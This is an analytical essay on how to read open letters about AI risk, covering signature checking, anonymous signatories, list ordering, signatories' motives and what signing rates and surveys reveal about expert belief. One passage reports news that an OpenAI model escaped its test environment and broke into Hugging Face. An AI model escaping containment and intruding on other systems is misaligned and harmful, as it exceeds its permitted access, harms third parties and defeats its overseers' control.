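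An email check shows that whoever filled in the form can read a particular mailbox. If the address belongs to a university or company, that is good evidence of the person's identity and employer. A free webmail address is almost no evidence of either, since anyone can open an account in someone else's name. Personal contact is more reliable, but someone at the organisation has to know each signatory or find a trustworthy way to reach them, which becomes slow after the first few hundred.

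The Future of Life Institute now publishes a name only after it passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared online that they signed. A public declaration is better for readers because they can look it up without relying on the organiser.

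Checking signatures delays their publication just when news coverage is heaviest. One LessWrong commenter had helped run an earlier petition, for which two people read every name before it appeared and added new ones every hour or two. The commenter guessed that checking emails would delay prominent signatories' names by 6 to 48 hours. Such a delay makes the first day's total smaller, and signatories may wonder why their names are missing, so the form should tell them how long to expect to wait.

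### Anonymous signatures

On akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, 267 entries, almost one in four, are anonymous and show only an employer. A reader can't tell whether an anonymous signatory at Google leads a research team or sells advertising, or whether two anonymous entries are the same person. No one can ask these signatories later what they meant, either. A cautious reader can exclude them, which leaves 867 people.

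Anonymity did less harm to *We Will Not Be Divided*, a 2026 letter from nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that they urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on military use of AI. The organisers verified signatories and let them stay anonymous, so readers had some assurance that each anonymous signatory was a real employee.

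The signatories accused the government of playing the two companies off against each other, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A Google employee who feared that OpenAI's staff would give in needed to know that many of them objected, but not which ones. A count of signatures is enough for that only if the signatures are verified, because one person could easily fake an unverified count.

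These employees also had more reason to stay anonymous. Their companies were reportedly negotiating the arrangement they opposed, whereas people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were agreeing with their own chief scientists. Signing anonymously lets people put an objection on record without revealing their names to managers or future employers.

That protection depends on how the organiser handles the records. Writing to a signatory's work address is the email check that best proves employment, but it is also the riskiest for a worried employee because the message passes through the employer's mail system. The organiser also ends up with a list of the people who wanted to stay hidden, which someone could leak or a court could demand. It would be safer to check a staff badge over a video call, record only that the person passed, and delete everything else. Even then, an anonymous signatory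 at a small company is easier to identify because colleagues would have few people to suspect. One of the anonymous entries in akrolsmir's copy comes from Imbue, a small AI company.

### Job titles, employers and "personal capacity"

Most signatories are listed with an employer, and many with a job title. These details show why a name matters, but they can also suggest that the employer agrees, so organisers often add a note that people are acting in a personal capacity. Reporters count signatures, but this note on the *Pacing the Frontier* site refers to the signatories' comments and does not mention their signatures.

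Such a note is hard to take at face value when the signatory runs the company. Dario Amodei signed, and Anthropic then removed most of the doubt by announcing, "We support this petition". Mowshowitz counts OpenAI as an endorser too, but the OpenAI passage he quotes doesn't mention the letter. In it, OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so.

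A company's endorsement changes what its employees' later signatures show, though it adds no experts to the list. An Anthropic employee who signed after the announcement was publicly agreeing with management. Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, whose employees therefore had less protection if they signed. The list gives no dates, so readers can't tell from it who signed before each announcement.

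Organisers may also change how a name appears. An OpenAI employee widely known online as "roon" reported signing under a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler". Many people in AI probably recognise "roon" more easily, so the change may have helped them identify the signatory. But signatories should see how their entry will look before they agree to it.

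Affiliations also go out of date. Jacob Coxon is on the July list as an Anthropic employee but announced a resignation six weeks later. Printing the date of signing next to each name would prevent confusion.

### The order of the names

The *Pacing the Frontier* site shows 20 signatories until the visitor asks for more. Most are chief scientists, company founders or other senior staff. Three of the 20 work at Meta, whose employees account for only 62 of the 1,134 names in akrolsmir's copy. More than half of the Meta employees are among the first 200 names, while Anthropic and OpenAI employees dominate the rest of the list. Whoever arranged the list seems to have deliberately mixed the companies near the top.

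The site also features five comments above the list, all from people at Thinking Machines, Meta and Google, although Anthropic and OpenAI employees account for about three quarters of the signatures.

A fair reason for this arrangement is that it shows rivals agreeing, which is the most newsworthy thing about the statement. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, called that agreement "striking" in an interview with Nolan. A list that opened with 200 Anthropic employees would hide it. But a visitor who sees only the first screen will think the support is spread more evenly than it is. Alphabetical order would avoid this problem, though few visitors would then scroll far enough to see John Schulman's name.

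A press release can have the same effect. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety highlighted signatories who wrote standard AI textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists. Their credentials don't show how qualified the other signatories are.

### Opening the list to everyone

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence began as a list of prominent people and became a mass petition within days. In the launch release, Hardin named scientists, religious leaders, actors and former officials, along with "hundreds of others". Far higher totals soon appeared in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* and *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, a newsletter from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

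| Date | Signatures | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | More than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
| 22 October 2025, by evening | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| November 2025 | 108,738 | PauseAI |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | The statement's own site |
| 3 August 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute's page of open letters |

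In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's statement site showed fewer signatures than PauseAI had reported eight months earlier. The site was either showing an old number or leaving out signatures that the institute counted elsewhere, so the list's apparent near-doubling in the following week was not real.

Most of the growth in signatures came from the public. The campaign's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, asks supporters to help "reach as many people as possible" and supplies posts to share. People could also sign Ekō's parallel petition. When the Future of Life Institute launched the statement, a forum user called plex said that Ekō's version seemed to involve less checking and that its signatures seemed to count toward the same total.

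Readers can therefore learn little about experts from the total. Between the launch release and the institute's newsletter at the end of the month, the number of Nobel laureates rose from five to eight, while the total rose about thirtyfold from the first 2,000. The total would have looked much the same whether 500 AI researchers or none had signed in November. Even the laureates are not all experts on AI. Hardin's named examples include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize.

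A large public total can still matter to a politician. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and breadth was plainly one of the aims. The institute could have shown both expert and public support by publishing separate totals for people who work on AI and everyone else.

An open list changes much less when the rule on who can sign is narrow. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,273 names on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The later count is 17% higher than the count on launch day.

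An organiser can also close the list, which fixes the total and ends the work of checking names, but people who change their minds later then have nowhere to say so. Some requests, however, expire while the list is still open. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still inviting people to sign the pause letter, more than three years after the letter requested a pause of at least six months, so it is hard to say what a person who signs it now is asking for.

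### A check for readers

1. Open the signing form without submitting it. It usually shows who may sign, whether people can stay anonymous, and whether the organiser asks for a work address.
2. Save a dated copy of the list, because names and titles change as well as totals.
3. Count named and anonymous signatories separately. If the organiser doesn't explain how it checked the anonymous ones, use the named total.
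4. Find the most surprising name and look for that person's own confirmation. LeCun's public opposition to the pause letter was a good reason to doubt that he had signed it.
5. Skip the top of the list, pick 60 names at random from the rest, and look each one up. If one entry in 20 is false, a sample of that size will contain at least one false entry about 95% of the time.
6. Note how many of those 60 people work on the technology. If half of them do, the true share among the names below the top is probably between 37% and 63%, which is rough but much better than guessing from the first screen.

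## Why people sign or decline

Most people who sign a statement never explain why, and those who decline usually say nothing in public. Carefully checking the list of signatories can confirm that real people signed, but it rarely reveals their reasons. The evidence about motives is therefore thin and comes mainly from one set of interviews, some published comments and a few public disputes.

### Early signatories of the pause letter

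In the spring of 2023, two MIT students asked some of the pause letter's first signatories why they had signed it (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They requested a half-hour interview and offered a questionnaire to people who were too busy. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they spoke with 21 signatories. The interviewees lived on five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and heads of companies.

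Almost none of the signatories had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some thought a pause would be wise anyway, while others considered it the wrong step. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic view expressed in parts of the letter.

A few signatories agreed with little of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, found that the letter matched his beliefs "on average". People's willingness to sign without agreeing with everything helps to explain how such a long letter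 collected so many names.

Everyone who responded thought AI development was moving too fast and hoped the letter would influence developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who researches how models behave in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with more public attention even if the moratorium failed.

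Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. His signature is therefore good evidence that he wanted such a statement to exist, but not that he believed any particular sentence in it.

People who signed the same letter, which warned of losing control of civilisation, also had different worries. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4, and would give up powerful AI if there were even a 1% chance that it would eradicate humankind. Vardi said, "Doomsday is not upon us", and worried about phishing, polarisation and lost jobs. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya.

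Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a university course, and nobody peer-reviewed it. Only about a quarter of their emails led to a contribution, and the people who didn't reply may have had different motives. Someone who agreed with the whole letter might have felt there was nothing to explain. The students deliberately wrote to more people from MIT. Because they set out to study signatories, they couldn't compare signatories with people who had refused. They mostly write "many" or "few" instead of giving counts, so their "large majority" can't be turned into a percentage.

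The timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, when signatories had a reason to distance themselves from its most dramatic lines. Interviewees also read and approved what the students wrote about them, which prevents misquotation but gives them a chance to soften their remarks.

The study's most useful finding, that a signatory may reject most of a text, still holds, because Vardi's case alone is enough to show it. Showing how common this is would take a much better sample.

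### Seventy comments on *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees who signed the 2026 statement could add a comment, and akrolsmir's launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* contains 70 of these comments. All but five give the writer's name. The table groups the comments by what the writer wants.

| What the writer wants | Comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown now or soon | 8 | Leo Gao, David Clyde |
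| The option to slow down later | 16 | Jeremy Hadfield, Dawn Song |
| To sign, but with doubts about pacing or about who would control it | 5 | Danny Sawyer, Joshua Achiam |
| Safety, cooperation or regulation, without a clear view on slowing down | 41 | Francesca Surraco, Grant Birkinbine |

The counts are approximate because some comments fit more than one row. Song, a vice-president at Meta, for example, wants the option to slow down but also warns that a badly designed system could do more harm than good.

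Gao, who works at OpenAI, describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and writes that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. Hadfield, at Anthropic, doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, but calls having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Sawyer, a researcher at Google, expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because, if someone does attempt it, a plan prepared in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

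Gao and Sawyer therefore want the same tools for nearly opposite reasons. Gao wants people to use them soon, while Sawyer wants them to guard against a clumsy attempt at something that may be a bad idea. Both can support a request for the tools, but they would probably disagree about a proposal to start using them next month.

Commenters can mean different things by "slow down." Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that it means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not a slower pace of research and development. By contrast, David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Lauren Deason of Meta supports international cooperation but wants much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI development means.

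Some people signed mainly to show others that they agreed. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, makes the common knowledge argument that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and different laboratories all see that the others also want to slow down. But Hadfield and Sawyer also signed, and neither says that AI development needs to slow down now. Klingner can learn from the list that they want the option to slow down, which is useful but less than he hoped for.

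Only 6% of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy commented, and they are not a representative sample. Meta employees wrote 14 of the comments, and almost a quarter of Meta's signatories commented, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. The comments are therefore much better evidence of the range of reasons for signing than of how common each reason is.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* disagree even more than those of *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main text has three sentences. The signatories first say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that does much of the work of building its successors, despite warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They then accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges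 and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power.

In its own announcement, the Center for AI Safety made more specific charges, which the signatories did not sign. According to Constantin's summary, the center says Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The center also says that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen safeguards.

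The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, three Fields medallists, and people on opposing sides of the AI debate. Nate Soares wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Max Tegmark's institute wants to prohibit its development. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. George Hotz, founder of the technology companies comma.ai and the tiny corp, also signed. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed this mixture partly to a text so vague that almost anyone could feel comfortable signing it.

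The next day, Soares published his own case against the company, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, under the username So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race, and he thinks Anthropic is not doing that.

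Holly Elmore, another signatory, runs PauseAI US. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

Verdon, by contrast, fears that Anthropic will use its influence over regulators to lock other developers into safety requirements, according to Dellinger. Hotz's reasons are less clear, because the statement's site lists names and titles without comments.

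The phrase "self-serving regulation" is broad enough for all of them to accept. The Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic weakened safety bills, whereas Verdon worries that the company will succeed in making the rules stricter. If a legislature proposed a demanding safety law for AI developers, Soares and Verdon would probably disagree about it. Their signatures show that both distrust Anthropic, but not what either wants a government to do about it.

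Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, treats the disagreement as a strength. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," he said, but all of them see a threat in a company that has convinced itself it should dominate for everyone's benefit. He has a point, since a belief that Soares and Verdon share is unlikely to come from one ideology. But the signers could share an interest in a weaker Anthropic. Verdon, Hotz and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin all run technology companies, and Dellinger thinks some of the signatures should carry a caveat.

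Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement publicly. The closest it came was a response two months earlier, after Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

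That defence only partly answers the later charges, because it rests on the policy that the center says Anthropic weakened. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still have withdrawn a promise to pause.

### Do company leaders mean what they sign?

An anonymous Anthropic employee complains in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that many people outside the frontier laboratories, including politicians, still think AI's capabilities "might be marketing". Critics suspect that the warnings are marketing too.

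The charge that company leaders sign out of self-interest is strong because it can be true even if they believe the warning. A chief executive who warns that a product could end humanity is also telling investors and recruits that it is extraordinarily powerful. If the text requires nothing of signatories, the company can go on building. If governments respond with licences or expensive tests, a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. A leader may believe the warning and still find it easier to believe because it helps the company.

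Some critics see this pattern in Anthropic's conduct. If the Center for AI Safety is right about Anthropic's pitch to investors, the company advertises to them the same capability it warns the public about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says the company has used a "veneer of safety" as marketing.

Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the framework proposed in *Pacing the Frontier* could make a few companies indispensable to "defining the dangers and writing the rules". The government would need their expertise to judge how fast AI was advancing, which would give the companies influence over any decision to slow it.

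Many signatories of the extinction statement have no AI company to promote, which partly answers the suspicion that it was marketing. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell would have been credible signatories without Sam Altman or Dario Amodei beside them. This defends the warning but does not show that the executives who signed were sincere.

Talk of extinction is also doubtful marketing, because it can frighten customers, attract regulators and give employees a reason to leave. Amodei, who had signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, seems to have been less forthcoming in a television interview two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Soares (So8res), the journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether Amodei earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and Amodei changed the subject. The closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of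 things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a critic choosing his examples, but this one fits the marketing theory badly, because if alarm helped sell shares, Amodei had a good reason to express it then.

The fact that these leaders keep building doesn't prove they are insincere either. Someone may believe that a technology is very dangerous, that others will build it anyway, and that it would be safer to get there first. Coxon resigned in protest and so had good reason to say if the warnings were a marketing trick. Yet the resignation message quoted by Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's employees as well aware of the dangers but "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon said that OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This is useful testimony about Anthropic's employees but weaker evidence about the executives who set the company's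 course.

Self-interest is also too easy an explanation for open letters. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter in favour of models that anyone can download. Scott argues that both letters would leave corporate power intact. But if commercial motives can explain both a request for restraint and a request for wider distribution, they can't show which request is mistaken. Meta's chief scientist even signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although the company itself signed the other letter.

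The best evidence would come from cases where a leader's stated fears conflict with their commercial interests. Suppose a bill would delay the largest companies' next models by three months and exempt smaller developers. A leader who wanted regulation as a barrier against small rivals would oppose it, while one who feared a reckless race should support it, at least if foreign competitors faced a similar delay.

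Lobbying records are better evidence of what a company's leader believes than signatures are, provided they show which clauses the company tried to change. Removing a pointless form from a safety bill is very different from removing a duty to test. It would also help to have private messages from before the leader had a product to sell, and to compare what the leader told the public and investors in the same week. A commitment to pause that an outsider could enforce would be better evidence still. That is why it matters whether Anthropic really dropped its own commitments in February.

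### Reasons for not signing

People who decline to sign may agree with most of the text. Nathan Lambert, who founded Trillium Labs and advocates openly available models, believes that Anthropic seeks power and doesn't acknowledge the risks it creates. But he did not sign the MisAnthropic Statement because he found it "too strong for my taste", as quoted by Dellinger. Although the statement is vague about what anyone should do, it explicitly calls the company reckless.

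Others may have been afraid to sign. Hendrycks wrote on Twitter that "numerous AI safety groups" had privately agreed with the statement but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the organisations meant to hold it accountable. He did not name the groups or say how many, and as an organiser he had an interest in suggesting that support was much wider than the list of signatories.

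His claim is still plausible, since groups that were afraid to sign would be unlikely to want him to name them. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI did sign, but they were already campaigning against the race to superintelligence and may have had less to lose. A reporter could test the claim by interviewing some of the groups that did not sign, in confidence.

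Even someone who shares a letter's concerns may not sign it. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed Yu-Ting Kuo, a former corporate vice-president at Microsoft who did not sign the pause letter. He regretted that his team had not foreseen government agencies using its facial recognition technology to harm citizens, and he wanted the technology industry to stop relying on forgiveness after serious mistakes. Several signatories they interviewed said much the same.

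A company's absence from a list is harder to interpret. No leader from Meta signed the extinction statement in 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly opposed the pause letter, which suggests that disagreement was part of the reason. Three years later Meta had a different chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote in an accompanying comment that frontier laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. AI had advanced a great deal by then, and the request was different, but the change also suggests that Meta's absence in 2023 had much to do with who ran its research.

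xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was notably absent in 2026. Akrolsmir's copy lists no xAI employees, even among the anonymous entries. They may have disagreed with the statement, worried about their jobs or never received an invitation. Musk's own views don't show which explanation is right, since he signed the much more demanding pause letter in 2023.

Some critics refused to sign because they thought talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Emily Bender made this objection to the extinction statement. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already made it in an essay on the pause letter, which they accused of ignoring "the real risks". Khlaaf makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's safety policies, which she thinks focus on possible future catastrophes and neglect harms from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

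These critics assume that public attention and regulators' time are limited, so time spent on extinction leaves less for fraud or discrimination. Vardi and Winfield shared many of their concerns about present harms, but signed the pause letter because they expected a dramatic warning to draw more attention to AI in general. Researchers could test whether the statements increased or reduced attention to present harms by comparing how often newspapers and legislatures discussed these harms before and after each statement, although they would have to allow for the growth in AI coverage already under way.

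## Estimating what experts believe from a list of names

To estimate what experts believe from a signed statement, a reader has to infer each signatory's belief from the wording, and then infer everyone else's belief from the people who signed. Readers often rely on both inferences when they treat a long list of signatories as a rough poll, for example by concluding that the people who build AI are worried because more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a warning. Simple arithmetic shows how weak both inferences can be.

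### What one signature leaves open

Suppose a statement reads "AI poses a real risk of human extinction", and everyone who puts that risk at 1% or more signs it. Two fields have 1,000 experts each. In the first, everyone puts the risk at 2%. In the second, half put it at 2% and half at 50%. All the experts in both fields sign, so the two lists look the same, even though the average estimate is 2% in the first field and 26% in the second.

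Stronger wording would separate these two fields. If only people who put the risk at 10% or more could honestly sign, nobody in the first field would sign and 500 people in the second would. But the same 500 names would appear whether those people all put the risk at 10% or all put it at 90%. A signature shows only that the signer's estimate is at or above the statement's threshold.

Soares complained that the opening of *Pacing the Frontier* hid a division of this kind. A better measured example comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares asked people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 whether they agreed with the 22-word extinction statement, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if outsiders did little to impede the companies building it.

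Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed with the sentence beforehand, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. So at least 36% of the group agreed with the sentence while putting the risk below 40%.

During the talk, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share of people who strongly agreed with the sentence rose from 73% to 85%. The share who agreed at all rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone had agreed already. If Soares had asked these 89 people for signatures instead, about three more would have signed after the talk than before it.

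These people had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers don't show what experts think. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. This difference doesn't show that the voters think extinction is more likely than the students do. A student could reject the sentence because extinction seems impossible, or because other problems seem more urgent.

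Signatories sometimes give elsewhere the probability that a statement leaves out. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed the employees' statement and wrote that having the option of a coordinated change of pace was "obviously good". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Nanda puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, and calls that "ridiculously high". Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed the same statement.

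Readers can also infer emotions that the text doesn't express. Mowshowitz wrote that the statement unmistakably shows that many laboratory employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some of their comments do sound frightened. But Dean Ball, who also signed, sounded more cautious than terrified. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development, and that he wanted a plan in case they did.

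### From signing rates to shares of a field

The number of signatures depends on how many people could sign, how many of them agree, and how likely someone who agrees is to sign. If nobody signs without agreeing, then:

share agreeing = signatures / (eligible people × chance that someone who agrees signs)

A reader can count the signatures and often estimate the number of eligible people, but usually has to guess the signing chance. A calculation by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, shows how much that guess matters. On the evening of 28 July 2026, Trask counted the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures from three employers and divided each count by the number of employees that employer had on LinkedIn. The first four columns below give his results, as reprinted by Mowshowitz, and the last three apply the formula to them.

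| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Share agreeing if half of those who agree sign | If one in five signs | If one in ten signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% | 49% | 98% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% | 10% | 19% |

The same 546 signatures could therefore mean that a fifth, half or almost all of Anthropic's employees agreed with the request, depending on the signing rate among those who agreed. None of the signing rates these estimates imply is absurd. For example, if 80% of the people who agree hear about the statement on its first day, half of those are willing to sign in public or anonymously, and half of the willing get around to it, only 20% of those who agree will have signed by the evening.

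A high signing rate is decent evidence of wide agreement, but a low one is poor evidence of disagreement. Since 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, at least that share agreed, provided that they meant what they signed. The true share was probably higher, because otherwise nearly every employee who agreed would have had to sign within hours. Google's rate fits a much wider range of agreement. It could come from a workforce in which 10% agree and one in five of those sign, or from one in which half agree and one in 25 of those sign.

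Anthropic's signing rate was five times Google's, but this doesn't show that its employees were five times as likely to agree with the statement. If 49% of employees at each company agreed, the same figures would result if 20% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google. Differences that large are plausible because Anthropic's management publicly supported the statement, and employees with many colleagues on the list were more likely to hear about it and to feel safe signing.

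The organisers probably also affected each person's chance of signing. Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. An employee is much more likely to sign if an organiser asks them personally than if they read about the statement in the news.

Trask's denominators include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, who may know little about AI research and may have less reason to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of Anthropic's employees on LinkedIn are researchers and that researchers supplied half of its signatures. The signing rate among researchers would then be 273 out of 1,113, or about 25%. The Google rate could instead be too high. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for the company's name, so the 199 may include people from other parts of Google, but Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219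 people.

The date also affects what the signatures show, because the statement appeared about a week after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its own model training because of it. Some employees may have changed their minds that week, while others may have acted on a belief they already held. Signatures from the second group would lengthen the list without meaning that more people agreed.

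A researcher could measure the signing chance by confidentially asking a random sample of employees whether they agreed and whether they had signed. If 100 of 200 agreed and 20 of those had signed, the signing chance would be 20%. But the same survey would also show that half the employees agreed, so nobody would need to estimate that from the list.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey on extinction risk is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading journals or conferences. Its organisers put differently worded questions to different respondents. In one version, 1,321 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

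The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the resulting headlines, which all said roughly that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was only the median answer, and respondents disagreed widely. Since at least half of them answered 5% or more, at least half could honestly have signed a statement saying the risk is at least 5%. Readers can calculate that from the survey, but they could not tell from the signatures that some respondents answered 0% and others 70%.

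The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans failing to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the probability should have been no higher than for the broader question. Many respondents evidently didn't have a settled number in mind, and the phrase "inability to control" probably made the danger easier to imagine. A drafter who adds a vivid cause to a statement could gain signatures in the same way.

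Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. Worried researchers may have been keener to answer, which would make the average too high. Scientific American argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective, and quoted a participant who regretted taking part. If everyone who didn't take part would have answered 0%, the mean for all invited researchers would be about 2.4%. That is unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out. The answers are also more than three years old and predate most of the AI systems that worried the 2026 signatories.

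A more recent survey gives lower figures for a somewhat different disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

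Asking about slow and rapid progress separately can show why experts' overall estimates differ. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity consider only these two scenarios. If one expert puts a 10% chance on rapid progress and the other puts a 90% chance on it, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, so they should come to agree as they see how fast AI advances. People who disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be may take much longer to agree.

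The institute also asked about much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 35% for the median member of the public. An expert can therefore think serious harm is likely and extinction very unlikely, and could be thinking of either one when signing a statement about "catastrophic risk".

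Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The 3% measures how many researchers rank existential risk above everything else, so it doesn't support the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). A researcher who thinks AI-generated disinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance could reasonably name disinformation first and still worry about extinction. The result is therefore compatible with the median of 5% in the 2023 survey.

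The open question has an advantage over a signed statement because it doesn't suggest an answer. Signatories of the extinction statement chose only whether to endorse someone else's description of the problem. Many of them might have described the main danger differently if the Center for AI Safety had asked them to use their own words.

In what appear to be earlier results from the same survey, about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour speed. The survey team complained that the range of views among researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Signed statements that lead with famous names can easily make this problem worse.

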